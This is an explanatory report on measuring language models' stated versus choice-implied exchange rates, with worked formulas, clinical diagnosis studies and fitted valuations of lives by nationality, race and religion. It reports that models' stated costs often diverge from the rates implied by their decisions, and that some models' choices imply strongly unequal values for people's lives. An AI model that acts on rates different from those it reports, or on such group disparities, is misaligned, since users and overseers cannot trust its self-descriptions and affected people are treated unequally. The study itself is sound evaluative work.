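# Stated and choice-implied value exchange rates in language models

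## Two ways to measure how a model trades one good against another

A value exchange rate is the amount of one good that is worth exactly one unit of another to whoever is choosing between them. Suppose a tenant is comparing two flats that differ only in rent and commute time. If she would pay at most £100 more a month to cut ten minutes from her commute, her exchange rate is £10 of monthly rent per minute. Exchange rates need not involve money. A doctor who would accept at most twenty false alarms to avoid one missed diagnosis has an exchange rate of twenty false alarms per missed diagnosis.

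Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now trade one good against another on people's behalf when they book a room, recommend a purchase or suggest a diagnosis. Anyone who relies on such a model has reason to want to know its exchange rates. One way to measure a rate is to ask the model for it, which gives a stated rate. The other is to give the model many choices, record which option it picks each time, and calculate the rate that best accounts for the picks, which gives a choice-implied rate. When the two differ, the model is making choices for the user at a different rate from the one it stated.

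### Asking for the number

Most of the question formats are older than language models. Economists have used them since the 1960s to estimate the value of things with no market price, such as clean air, and health researchers use them to compare treatments. Carson and Louviere (2011), in *A Common Nomenclature for Stated Preference Elicitation Approaches*, sort the formats by what the respondent has to produce. In a "matching" question the respondent gives a number that would make two things equal in value, while in a discrete choice question they only pick from the options offered.

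In the simplest matching question, respondents give the highest price they would pay for a good. In the time trade-off, a medical version, they give the number of years in good health that they consider equal to a fixed number of years in poor health. The form closest to an exchange rate is the person trade-off, which Nord (1995) discusses in *The Person-trade-off Approach to Valuing Health Care Programs*. Respondents say how many outcomes of one kind are worth as much to society as a given number of another kind. Respondents can also state their weights directly. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models how heavily they weighed a missed diagnosis relative to a false alarm.

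People find these questions hard. Carson and Louviere point out that few people know the most they would pay for something, because shops post a price and the customer takes it or leaves it. Many respondents therefore leave open questions unanswered. Researchers tried to help by suggesting a starting figure and raising or lowering it until the answer changed, but this biased the final figure towards the starting one. Carson and Czajkowski's *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation* traces this effect through the early surveys. Nord's method needs fairly large groups to limit random error, and he says the starting number may also affect the result.

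A model's stated rate also depends on how the question is asked. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, used a published survey on river and lake quality to ask four models, as advisers to a household, for the highest yearly tax worth paying for a given improvement. When the models could reason before naming a figure, instead of replying with only a dollar amount, Claude Haiku 4.5's answers rose by a factor of 2.8 and GPT-4o's by a factor of 2.3. A single question therefore gives an unreliable estimate of a model's stated rate.

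### Choices at varying quantities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models a forced choice between two descriptions of the world, labelled A and B. They asked which the model would prefer and accepted only the letter as an answer. To measure exchange rates, they made each option a quantity of some good, "N units of X", and varied N.

They also asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, since a model may favour whichever option comes first. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between hotel rooms and set aside four small models, partly because they kept picking the first room regardless of what it offered. Such a model's pooled answers split evenly between the options at every quantity, which looks like perfect indifference. A forced choice also makes a model pick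 an option even when it values both equally or when its answer depends on something the question leaves out. Some studies add a neutral option for this reason.

### Fitting a rate

With N units of X on one side and a single unit of Y on the other, the usual curve is

$$P(\text{choose X}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-b(\ln N - \ln r))}$$

Here r is the exchange rate, in units of X per unit of Y, and b measures how sharply choices respond to quantity. When N equals r, the exponent is zero and the model picks the two options equally often, so r is also the indifference point. The odds of choosing X over Y are $(N/r)^b$. Whatever the starting quantity, doubling the amount of X multiplies these odds by about 2.8 if b is 1.5 and barely changes them if b is close to zero.

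Take an invented case. A model chooses between repairing N park benches (X) and planting one tree (Y). With one bench on offer it goes for the bench 10% of the time, and with ten benches 78% of the time. The logarithm of the odds is ln(0.10/0.90), or −2.20, at the first point and ln(0.78/0.22), or 1.27, at the second. It rises by 3.46 while ln N rises by 2.30, so b is about 1.5. The line crosses zero where ln N is 2.20/1.5, about 1.46, which puts r at about 4.3 benches to the tree. (Two points fix two unknowns exactly. Real studies use many quantities and repeated draws, and only then can anyone see whether the curve fits.)

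Suppose the same model says, when asked directly, that a bench and a tree are worth the same. Its stated rate is then 1, which differs from the rate implied by its choices by a factor of 4.3. At N = 2, the stated rate implies that two benches are better than one tree, but the fitted curve predicts that the model picks the tree about 76% of the time.

The curve comes from a random utility model, in which each option has a steady value plus some noise and the chooser takes the higher total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities take exactly this logistic form. Yamin and colleagues fitted that version. Mazeika and colleagues used ordinary bell-curve noise, which gives an S-shape that is nearly the same, and for the steady value of N units of each good they fitted $a \ln N + c$, with a separate a and c per good. Setting N units of X equal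 to M units of Y gives

$$\ln N = \frac{a_Y \ln M + c_Y - c_X}{a_X}$$

With M = 1 the right-hand side becomes $(c_Y - c_X)/a_X$, which is the ln r of the first formula. If the two goods have different values of a, the exchange rate changes with the quantities traded, so a published rate needs to include those quantities. For example, if the tree's curve is a quarter steeper than the bench's and one tree is worth four benches to the model, ten trees are worth about 71 benches.

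A fit like this identifies only ratios. Yamin and colleagues note that multiplying every cost and the noise by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged. In the bench example, such a constant does not change r, so a steady chooser and an erratic one can have the same exchange rate and differ only in b.

Putting quantity on a logarithmic scale is a modelling decision with some support. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that the gap between two lengths was much easier to read out of a small model's internal activity on a log scale than on a linear one. That result concerns judging which length is greater, and valuing things may work differently. Mazeika and colleagues found that log curves often fitted their value data very well. Alexander and Kling used a linear scale for money, as economists commonly do.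 They modelled the probability of a yes vote at tax $t$ as $1/(1+\exp(-(\alpha-\beta t)))$, which makes the maximum worth paying $\alpha/\beta$. When choices span several orders of magnitude, using a log rather than a linear scale can change the fitted rate a good deal.

The probabilities can be estimated by sampling a model's answer repeatedly, but this takes many runs. They can also be calculated from the model's scores. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a score for every candidate. If the whole answer is a single letter, the log odds of "A" over "B" are the difference between their two scores, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) starts from this difference. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compares the two methods in a simulated shop where a model bought nappies at various prices.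 Counting purchases took about 24 times as many runs as reading the probabilities to reach the same accuracy. Reading the probabilities requires access to the scores, and the method is harder to apply to models that reason at length before they answer.

### Several features at once

Options usually differ in more than one respect, so researchers can fit an attribute weight to each feature, which measures how much it counts in the choice. Reusens and colleagues did this with 240 pairs of hotel rooms that varied in view, floor, club access, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight on price gives the price that the model's choices imply for that feature. The implied price of hotel club access was about HK$1,874 a night for Llama 3.3 70B, HK$1,349 for GPT-4o and HK$849 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with HK$437 in an earlier survey of actual guests.

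Those figures are less reliable than they look. The club had the longest description of any feature, and when the researchers cut that description to a bare mention, Llama's figure fell to HK$864. Gemini's price for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562 when the researchers told it that the user was on a business trip and the company was paying for everything. Gemini probably responded sensibly by giving price little weight. The huge figure comes mostly from the calculation, which divides by the effect of price on the model's choices and so gives very large values for every feature when that effect is near zero.

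Sometimes a model's choices imply no rate even though the model will state one. Alexander and Kling also put their water-quality policies to models as yes-or-no votes, at ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 a year. At a household income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 draws of the first round, including those at $3,000, so its votes gave no indifference point. When the researchers asked the same model for a maximum, its median answers ran from $575 to $1,650, though for a richer household. The researchers had not swapped the order of Yes and No, so a habit of answering yes could account for the result. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 voted yes less often as the tax rose, and never at $3,000.

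### How far apart are two rates?

The most direct comparison is the log ratio, the logarithm of the fitted rate divided by the stated rate. For the benches it is ln(4.3/1), or 1.46. The logarithm treats gaps in either direction alike, so a model whose fitted rate was 4.3 times below its stated one would score −1.46. The log ratio doesn't take b into account. With b at 1.5, the one-for-one claim is badly wrong at N = 2. If b were 0.2, the log ratio would be the same, but the model would pick the tree only 54% of the time at N = 2. The log ratio also can't be computed for a flat curve like Haiku's, or for a model that declines to name a number.

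Studies with many goods often use a rank correlation to compare orderings. *Mind the Gap* (2026) has models choose which of two values matters more in the abstract, then choose actions in about 3,000 dilemmas. Each set of answers produces a ranking of sixteen values. Rankings can be compared even when differences in format would make a comparison of numbers unreliable, but they discard magnitudes. If a model's stated values for three goods are 1, 2 and 3 units and its choices imply 1, 20 and 300, the rank correlation is still perfect. The correlation is undefined if the stated values are all equal, because they have no order.

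The remaining measure is the share of choices that the stated rate predicts correctly, which comes closest to what a user cares about. It depends heavily on which questions the experimenter asks. At 20, 50 and 100 benches, the one-for-one claim predicts about 96% of the invented model's choices, because nearly any rate would at those quantities. At 2, 3 and 4 benches, it predicts only 36%. The fitted rate predicts only 64% there, because choices near the indifference point are mostly noise, and a fair test has to report that ceiling too. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) shows the same dependence when an AI agent predicts people's choices. The agent matched 95% of choices on easy questions and 66% on hard ones when it worked from people's own statements, and 99% and 69% when it worked from their past choices.

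### What counts as "revealed"

Economists call data "revealed preference" when it comes from what people do in real markets, and "stated preference" when it comes from a survey. By this definition, a hypothetical choice between A and B is a stated preference, just like a price someone names. Carson and Louviere find both terms "somewhat deceptive" and would use them only to indicate the general type of data.

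Papers on language models have adopted the economic terms "stated" and "revealed" preferences but define them differently. Mazeika and colleagues call their forced choices stated preferences, as economists would. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, use "stated" only for a yes-or-no answer about a general principle and call choices inside a short scenario "revealed". Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that nothing in those scenarios actually happens. In their experiments, a model had to do the task it picked, such as 40 temperature conversions instead of 20.

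Another reason to be careful with Gu and colleagues' comparison is that the numbers can differ between a general question and its matching scenario. One of their general questions is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, while a matching scenario has a car that must hit two people to spare five. By their definition, a model that says yes to the first and refuses the second has departed from its principle. But anyone who consistently requires at least three lives saved for each one lost would give the same answers. Without a fitted exchange rate, we can't tell whether the model's answer changed because the numbers changed or because it applied a different rate.

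This report uses three terms to avoid confusion. A stated rate is the exchange rate a model gives when asked for it. A choice-implied rate is estimated by a fit to the model's choices, which are hypothetical unless otherwise noted. An enacted choice is one whose consequence the model carries out or receives. The published labels map onto these terms as follows.

| Work | What the model does | Label in the paper | Level |
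|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and Kling | Names the highest tax worth paying | Stated | Stated rate |
| Alexander and Kling | Votes yes or no at varied taxes | Stated | Choice-implied rate |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Picks A or B between described outcomes | Stated | Choice-implied rate |
| Gu and colleagues | Picks A or B inside a scenario | Revealed | Hypothetical choice, no rate fitted |
| *Mind the Gap* | Picks actions in dilemmas | Revealed | Hypothetical choice, ranks only |
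| Yamin and colleagues | Diagnoses or defers on written cases | Revealed | Choice-implied rate |
| Wang and colleagues | Picks a task, then does it | Revealed | Enacted choice |

The boundary of the last level is slightly unclear. For longer office tasks, Wang and colleagues cut the model off after 300 tokens to save money, so it never finished the work it had chosen, although it could not have known that when it chose. Alexander and Kling do not test this level. They compare open answers with votes, which in their terms tests convergent validity, or whether two measures of the same thing agree. Comparing what a model says with what it does when it acts would test criterion validity, which they did not attempt because their models never pay the tax.

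## Missed diagnoses against false alarms: reported and fitted costs

Diagnosis is a good setting for comparing stated and choice-implied rates because a doctor's exchange rate between missed diagnoses and false alarms determines which patients the doctor calls ill. Yamin and colleagues gave models short descriptions of patients and estimated from their diagnoses how many false alarms each model treated as equal to one missed diagnosis. They then asked the same models to state their own figures. The stated figures were often higher than the estimates and accounted for far fewer of the diagnoses. Prompt wording and the scoring method explain some of that gap, though probably not all.

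### From an exchange rate to a threshold

Someone who has to call a patient ill or well can make two mistakes. Calling a healthy patient ill is a false alarm, or false positive, and costs $c_{FP}$. Calling an ill patient well is a miss, or false negative, and costs $c_{FN}$. If the probability of illness is $p$, calling the patient ill goes wrong with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. Calling the patient well has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Calling the patient ill is the cheaper option when

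$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}} = \frac{1}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}}$$

Here r is the exchange rate, in false alarms per missed diagnosis. Medicine has had a version of this rule since 1980, when Pauker and Kassirer set the threshold for treating a patient at the harm of treatment divided by the sum of its harm and benefit (recounted in Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*).

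If a missed diagnosis counts as much as 10 false alarms, calling a patient ill is the better choice when the probability of illness is above 1/11, or about 0.09. At a rate of 2, the threshold is about 0.33. For a patient with a 0.2 probability of illness, calling the patient ill has an expected loss of 0.8 false alarms at either rate. Calling the patient well has an expected loss of 2.0 false alarms at a rate of 10 and 0.4 at a rate of 2. A model whose stated rate is 10 but whose choices follow a rate of 2 will therefore call this patient well, although its stated rate favors calling the patient ill. The two rates lead to the same decision for patients below 0.09 or above 0.33, so a test can reveal the mismatch only if it includes patients in between.

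Doctors can also put off the diagnosis and order more tests. If deferral costs $c_D$ whether or not the patient has the disease, and $d = c_D/c_{FP}$, then deferring has the lowest expected cost when $p$ lies between $d/r$ and $1-d$. This makes $r$ harder to infer from the decisions. With $r = 10$ and $d = 0.5$, the model should defer between 0.05 and 0.5. With $r = 2$ and $d = 0.1$, it should defer between 0.05 and 0.9. The model should now defer for the patient at 0.2 under both sets of costs, although their exchange rates differ by a factor of five. The two sets lead to different decisions for a patient at 0.7, but only because $d$ differs.

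### How the study worked

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks. The structural heart disease task used records from Columbia University Medical Center, and the diabetes task used a US government health survey. The tasks on fever in children and colic in crying infants used probability models that clinicians had specified.

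The researchers first described a patient and asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition, without mentioning costs. In a separate query, they gave the same description and asked whether the model could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. Answering "No" when asked whether it could make a decision counted as deferring.

The third step was to fit the costs. Write $L$ for the expected cost of each action: $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ for ill, $p\,c_{FN}$ for well and $c_D$ for defer. The random utility model gives the probability of each action $a$ as

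$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-L(a)}}{e^{-L(\text{ill})}+e^{-L(\text{well})}+e^{-L(\text{defer})}}$$

Suppose $c_{FP}$ is 4, $c_{FN}$ is 8 and $c_D$ is 2. The exchange rate is then 8/4, or two false alarms per miss. For the patient at 0.2, the formula gives an 11% chance of "ill", a 53% chance of "well" and a 36% chance of deferral. The fitting routine searches for the three costs that make the model's decisions, taken together, most probable.

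Last, the researchers asked each model to put numbers on the three costs, once for the condition in general and again for individual patients, with the description included.

To compare the stated costs with the fitted ones, they counted how often each set predicted the model's choice. For each patient, they took the probability the model had given, worked out which action had the lowest expected cost, and checked whether the model had chosen it. As with the benches, even the correct costs will fail to predict many close choices. For the patient in the worked example, a model that followed the formula exactly would choose the action with the lowest expected cost only 53% of the time.

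### Stated costs matched fewer decisions

All the models tended to report a higher ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost than the one fitted to their decisions. GPT-5 also overstated the cost of deferring at both settings. The table gives the percentage of decisions that each set of costs matched.

| Model | Costs | Heart | Colic | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | Stated, general | 43.0 | 32.5 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 24.2 |
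| GPT-5 Minimal | Stated, per patient | 54.0 | 35.5 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5 Minimal | Fitted | 82.7 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 98.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5 High | Stated, general | 81.5 | 64.4 | 46.0 | 40.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 High | Stated, per patient | 71.5 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 36.0 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5 High | Fitted | 84.3 | 60.8 | 73.3 | 80.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Stated, general | 47.0 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 42.0 | 54.8 |
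| Llama 4 Scout | Stated, per patient | 68.0 | 62.0 | 69.5 | 42.0 | 60.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fitted | 49.5 | 60.3 | 60.1 | 75.2 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Stated, general | 64.0 | 32.5 | 34.5 | 34.0 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Stated, per patient | 61.7 | 35.3 | 23.4 | 9.1 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fitted | 75.5 | 62.5 | 61.1 | 93.4 | 73.1 |

Averaged over the four tasks, the general stated costs matched 24% to 58% of decisions, depending on the model, the per-patient stated costs matched 28% to 60%, and the fitted costs matched 61% to 82%. Picking one of the three actions at random would match a third of the decisions on average, so GPT-5 Minimal's stated costs did worse than chance. That suggests a systematic mismatch, because noise in the answers would pull the figure towards a third, not below it.

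Diabetes accounts for much of the difference. Averaged over models, the fitted costs beat the per-patient stated costs by 65 percentage points for diabetes, 23 for fever, 16 for colic and 9 for heart disease.

The per-patient stated costs matched more decisions than the fitted ones in four of the sixteen pairings of model and task. These were Llama on heart disease, colic and fever, and GPT-5 High on colic. This can happen because the fit maximises the probability of the observed decisions rather than the number of matches. Across all four tasks, Llama's per-patient costs did about as well as the fitted ones (60.4% against 61.3%). So the finding that stated costs describe decisions badly holds for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 but hardly at all for Llama.

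The match rate also mixes two comparisons, because it falls when a model misstates either the cost of a miss or the cost of deferral. As the example with the patient at 0.2 showed, a wrong exchange rate can go unnoticed if both sets of costs favour deferral. GPT-5 Minimal overstated the deferral cost and had the lowest match rates, which is consistent with deferral causing much of the mismatch. DeepSeek-R1 fits this explanation less well, because its stated costs also matched badly but the researchers report no similar exaggeration of its deferral cost. Scoring the forced yes-or-no answers separately would have been more informative about how models weigh misses against false alarms.

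### What the costs should be and what they are

Yamin and colleagues present the self-reports as a test of whether models can describe the goals behind their decisions. But the general prompt tells the model that it is helping to design a clinical decision support system and asks what the relative costs "should be", which is a question about norms.

A family doctor might say that a screening programme should treat a missed cancer as equal to a hundred false alarms, and still refer her own patients as though it were equal to twenty. Both figures can be honest, and she would have misreported her rate only if someone had asked about her own referrals and she had said a hundred. It is also reasonable for the figures to differ, because more false alarms are acceptable from a tool that alerts a doctor than from a doctor who makes the final decision.

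The per-patient prompt drops the talk of designing a system and says that the model is helping to decide about one patient. Match rates barely changed on average. So the design framing is probably not the main cause of the gap, but this prompt also asks what the costs "should be", and the study has no condition that asks what they are. A better question would be "In cases like these, how many false alarms do you treat as equal to one missed diagnosis?", or "At what probability do you start to call a patient ill?" (Researchers have put questions of this kind to models trained to report their own weights.)

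The result matters to users under either reading. A hospital that asks a model how to weigh the two errors, and then lets it make diagnoses, would get decisions that depart from the model's own advice. The study can't show that the models don't know their own exchange rates, because it never asked for them.

### How firm are the fitted costs?

The comparison favors the fitted costs. The study's formulas use the same patients to fit the costs and to count the matches, and the researchers describe no held-out set. Overfitting probably adds little, since there are only three costs to estimate. The larger problem is that the costs were fitted to the decisions, while the models stated theirs without access to those decisions, so the fitted costs should match better. The 61% to 82% is therefore closer to a ceiling on what one set of costs can explain than to a competing prediction. A fairer test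 would fit the costs on half of the patients and score both sets on the other half.

The two sets of match rates may not cover the same decisions. Nearly all the rates for general stated costs are multiples of 0.5 percentage points, as they would be with 200 patients, but most of the rates for fitted costs are not.

A second difficulty is that in some conditions the models deferred on almost every patient, and the fitted cost of deferral came out near zero. Such decisions imply that deferral has a low cost compared with both errors, but they contain very little information about how the errors compare with each other. They also make a high match rate easy to get. On diabetes, GPT-5 Minimal's stated costs matched 0% of its decisions and its fitted costs matched 98.6%. It seems to have deferred nearly every time while stating costs under which it never should. If so, always deferring would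 match about as many decisions as the fitted costs do, but the study doesn't report that baseline.

The wording may also have encouraged deferral. The decision prompt includes the question "Can you make a decision", to which a model could answer "No" simply because the description lacks detail. The cost prompt defines deferral as "deferring to further testing", which has a price. A consistent model could therefore give answers to the two prompts that no single deferral cost explains.

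#### Handing the model its own probability

When the researchers added the model's own earlier probability estimate to the decision prompt, the fitted costs changed substantially. The models deferred less, so the fitted cost of deferral rose. Their decisions also became much more regular, with refitted costs matching 85% of Llama's decisions, 87% of GPT-5 Minimal's, 95% of DeepSeek-R1's and all of GPT-5 High's. On heart disease, the match for Llama rose from 49.5% to 100%, so its original decisions had evidently not followed the probabilities it gave in the separate query.

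Yamin and colleagues conclude that a model's decision policy depends on whether the prompt makes the uncertainty explicit. That may be right, but their prompts also differed in the sample answer included at the end to show the format. It was "Can decide: No" in the baseline prompt and "Can decide: Yes" in the prompts that supplied a probability or a set of costs. Models sometimes copy an example's content along with its format, and the study doesn't separate this effect from the effect of the probability. The sample answer could explain some of the heavy deferral at baseline and some of the drop afterwards.

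A fitted rate also depends on the probability that the researchers attribute to the model. When they added random noise that moved the probabilities by about 10%, the typical fitted ratio changed by at most 2.5%. Averaging five estimates per patient changed it by less than 2%. Random errors mostly cancel out, but a consistent shift would not. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports that introducing payoffs in a prompt moved the probabilities of six small open models by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond what sampling noise would produce, although the evidence was the same. Suppose a model's probability always rose by 0.16 when it had to decide. If it acted on a rate of 2, it would start calling patients ill when the probability it reported separately was 0.17, and a researcher would fit a rate of about 4.8.

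As a partial check on this, the researchers in the May study asked for the probabilities again with the costs in the prompt and refitted the exchange rates. The median change was 0.12 for GPT-5 Minimal, 0.14 for GPT-5 High and 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1, but 0.59 for Llama. The GPT-5 estimates therefore look fairly safe from this problem, and Llama's less so.

Even a perfect estimate of a model's own rate can differ from the rate its diagnoses put into practice, because the model's probabilities may be poorly calibrated. Suppose a model starts calling people ill when it puts the probability at 0.1, which implies a rate of 9 false alarms per missed diagnosis. If 30% of the people it rates at 0.1 are in fact ill, its actual threshold is 0.3 and its rate in practice is about 2.3. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, found that most of the newer models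 they tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities, although the models ranked patients by risk very well.

### Telling a model which costs to use

A gap between stated and fitted costs could also arise if a model describes its aims honestly but fails to carry them out. The May study tested for this by adding the three costs to the decision prompt and refitting, to see whether the model's decisions followed the costs it was given.

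The researchers measured movement on a logarithmic scale, as a share of the distance from the model's baseline rate to the target. If the baseline rate is 2, the target is 10 and the new fitted rate is 5, the rate has moved 57% of the way. They counted anything from 80% to 120% as on target, which here means a rate between about 7.2 and 13.8.

The rates usually moved in the right direction, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 High landed on target more often than the other models, GPT-5 Minimal most often fell short, and Llama most often overshot. Rates moved away from the target in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 High and 25% for GPT-5 Minimal, and most often for DeepSeek-R1. Some of these failures may be trivial, because a small drift counts as a large move in the wrong direction when a model starts close to the target. For example, a rate that goes from 9 to 8 when the target is 10 scores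 worse than −100%.

The pattern across models is compatible with models reporting their costs honestly but applying them poorly. GPT-5 High followed supplied costs best, and its general stated costs matched the most decisions. GPT-5 Minimal most often failed to follow supplied costs, and its stated costs matched the fewest decisions. Four configurations are too few to establish a connection between these two results.

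Yamin and colleagues then tested whether the fitted costs could predict how much a prompt would improve a model's decisions, as judged by the supplied costs. They replaced the model's baseline costs with the supplied ones, held its probabilities fixed and calculated how much its decisions would improve if it acted on those costs and probabilities. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when they instead used costs refitted to the decisions made after the prompt.

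They take the difference to mean that the prediction errors come mostly from models adopting the supplied costs imperfectly. That is a reasonable reading, but the costs behind the 0.91 were fitted to the same decisions they are supposed to predict, so the high correlation shows mainly that one set of costs describes those decisions well. The 0.56 correlation, which explains about 31% of the variation, is the better guide to predictive power because its predictions don't depend on the decisions made after the prompt.

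The same exercise predicted poorly for probabilities. The researchers gave the models accurate probabilities and predicted the improvement, assuming the models' costs would stay the same. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when the predictions also included the change in costs, again refitted to the new decisions. A prompt meant to correct a model's beliefs also changed the rate at which it traded misses against false alarms and deferrals.

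#### Newer models and emergency triage

Newer models follow supplied rates more closely. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at three reasoning settings each on 1,248 variants of physician-written cases. The models decided only whether the patient should go to the emergency department now. They could not defer, so a single threshold determines the exchange rate. The researchers supplied seven rates, which ranged from treating a missed emergency as one hundredth as bad as an unnecessary visit to treating it as 100 times as bad.

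With reasoning on, the GPT and DeepSeek models tracked the supplied rate closely over most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning hardly responded to the supplied rate. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. Part of the improvement over the May study may come from the prompt, which told the model it was trained in decision analysis and should minimise the expected cost.

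The researchers also tried giving the threshold directly, for instance by telling the model to say yes at a probability of 0.09 or more. The results were similar. The models that fell short therefore seem to have difficulty comparing a patient's probability with the threshold, and converting a cost ratio into a threshold was probably not their main obstacle.

When the prompt named no rate, the models favoured safety moderately to strongly, and the rate varied with both the model and the reasoning setting. The study didn't ask the models to state their own rates, so it can't show whether newer models state them more accurately. If a future test finds that a model states a rate of 10 but acts on 2, inability to apply a rate is a less likely explanation when the model follows a supplied rate of 10 almost exactly.

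Telling GPT-5-mini, the smallest GPT model, to treat a miss as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit raised the share of clear emergencies it sent to hospital by about 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Lowering the threshold for referral ordinarily catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms. The absence of extra false alarms suggests that the model's unprompted decisions did not follow any single threshold. If so, a fitted rate summarises them poorly.

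#### Where supplied rates fail

Liu and colleagues studied how much the wording matters. They described 768 patients from a public diabetes dataset to four older open models (Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, each at two sizes) and asked them to classify each patient as high or low risk. Each prompt gave one of eleven cost ratios, from 20:1 in favour of catching illness to 20:1 in favour of avoiding false alarms, phrased in one of three ways.

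A model that uses the ratio should lean towards "high" as misses become more costly, and towards "low" as false alarms do. When the researchers raised each cost from 2 to 20 times the other, only two of the twelve pairings of model and phrasing passed. The two larger models passed with the original phrasing, but failed with both paraphrases, one of which was "A missed diagnosis is [X]-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert". In many of the failures, a bigger number pushed the answer the same way whichever error it applied to. Yet the researchers could read from the internal activity of all four models which error the prompt had made more costly.

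In the fine-tuning study, Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in the same response, so a changed belief can't explain a mismatch between them. They stated the costs in eight different forms, such as an insurance premium or a bet, across 200 cases. When the small models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. Asking them to reason first cut that share to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger ones. Fine-tuning on the threshold rule also helped, but models trained to answer directly still got 16% to 43% of decisions wrong when the costs were described in a way that the training had left out.

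The researchers also replaced one or both costs in some prompts with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. No threshold exists in that case, so the right response is to report the missing cost and decline to decide. Before fine-tuning, models that answered directly correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. Fine-tuning raised this to 85% for one model and at least 93% for the other five.

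## Lives in different countries: fitted rates and claims of equality

Doctors disagree about how many false alarms equal one missed diagnosis, so a wide range of rates would be defensible there. But most people would say that saving one person in one country is worth the same as saving one person in another, and a chatbot would probably give the same answer. Any fitted rate far from one then looks like a contradiction. In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues published rates of about ten to one for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Critics and defenders have since argued over whether the method exposed a bias that the model's stated answers contradict, or turned near-indifference into a large number.

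### Fitting a rate between lives

The outcomes in the experiment were short descriptions, such as a certain number of people from a certain country surviving a terminal illness. The researchers usually ran each question ten times, with the forced-choice prompt "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" Asking about every pair would have taken too many queries, so they began with a random selection, fitted utilities to the answers, and then asked about pairs that had rarely come up and whose utilities looked close.

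They fitted the bell-curve version of the random utility model, known as a Thurstonian model. If outcome $x$ has mean utility $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, then

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. At this stage "10 people from Japan" and "100 people from Japan" are simply two separate outcomes, and nothing forces the hundred to come out ahead of the ten.

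In a second step, the researchers accounted for the quantity $N$ by fitting the line $a \ln N + c$ to each country's mean utilities, and they dropped any good whose points lay too far from its line. As an invented example, suppose the line is $0.5\ln N + 1.00$ for Japan and $0.5\ln N - 0.15$ for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 1.00. The American line reaches 1.00 when $\ln N$ is 1.15/0.5, or 2.3, so about ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life.

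The researchers found roughly the same ten-to-one rate between these two countries for GPT-4o. American lives were valued well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. In a similar experiment on religion, about ten Christian lives equalled one atheist life.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, but it was not the only model to show this pattern. In October 2025 an independent writer applied a similar method to newer models, varying race and sex. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices implied that saving a white person was worth an eighth as much as saving a Black person and an eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5's choices implied almost equal values for all racial groups except white people, who were valued at a twentieth of the others. Grok 4 Fast's implied values were roughly equal across race and sex. The ratios by sex were mostly smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5's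 choices implied that a man was worth about two thirds as much as a woman, and those of GPT-5 Mini, an outlier, implied that one woman was worth 4.35 men.

In the dispute about method, the GPT-5 result is evidence that forced choice doesn't always inflate small differences into large ratios. If it did, the rates between the other groups should have spread out too, but they stayed close to one. The format alone therefore doesn't explain the exception for white people.

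In the same replication, Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" as the most valuable of the immigration categories, more than 40 times as valuable as native-born Americans, and "illegal aliens" as the second least valuable. The two labels name largely the same people, so the exchange rate between them should be about one, but it is above 40. The choices must have depended largely on the tone of the label. Labels for races and nationalities have a tone too, which may affect their fitted rates in the same way.

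### Letting the model answer "equal"

Mazeika and colleagues write that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright. They give no count of denials, so the remark alone is weak evidence about the stated rate.

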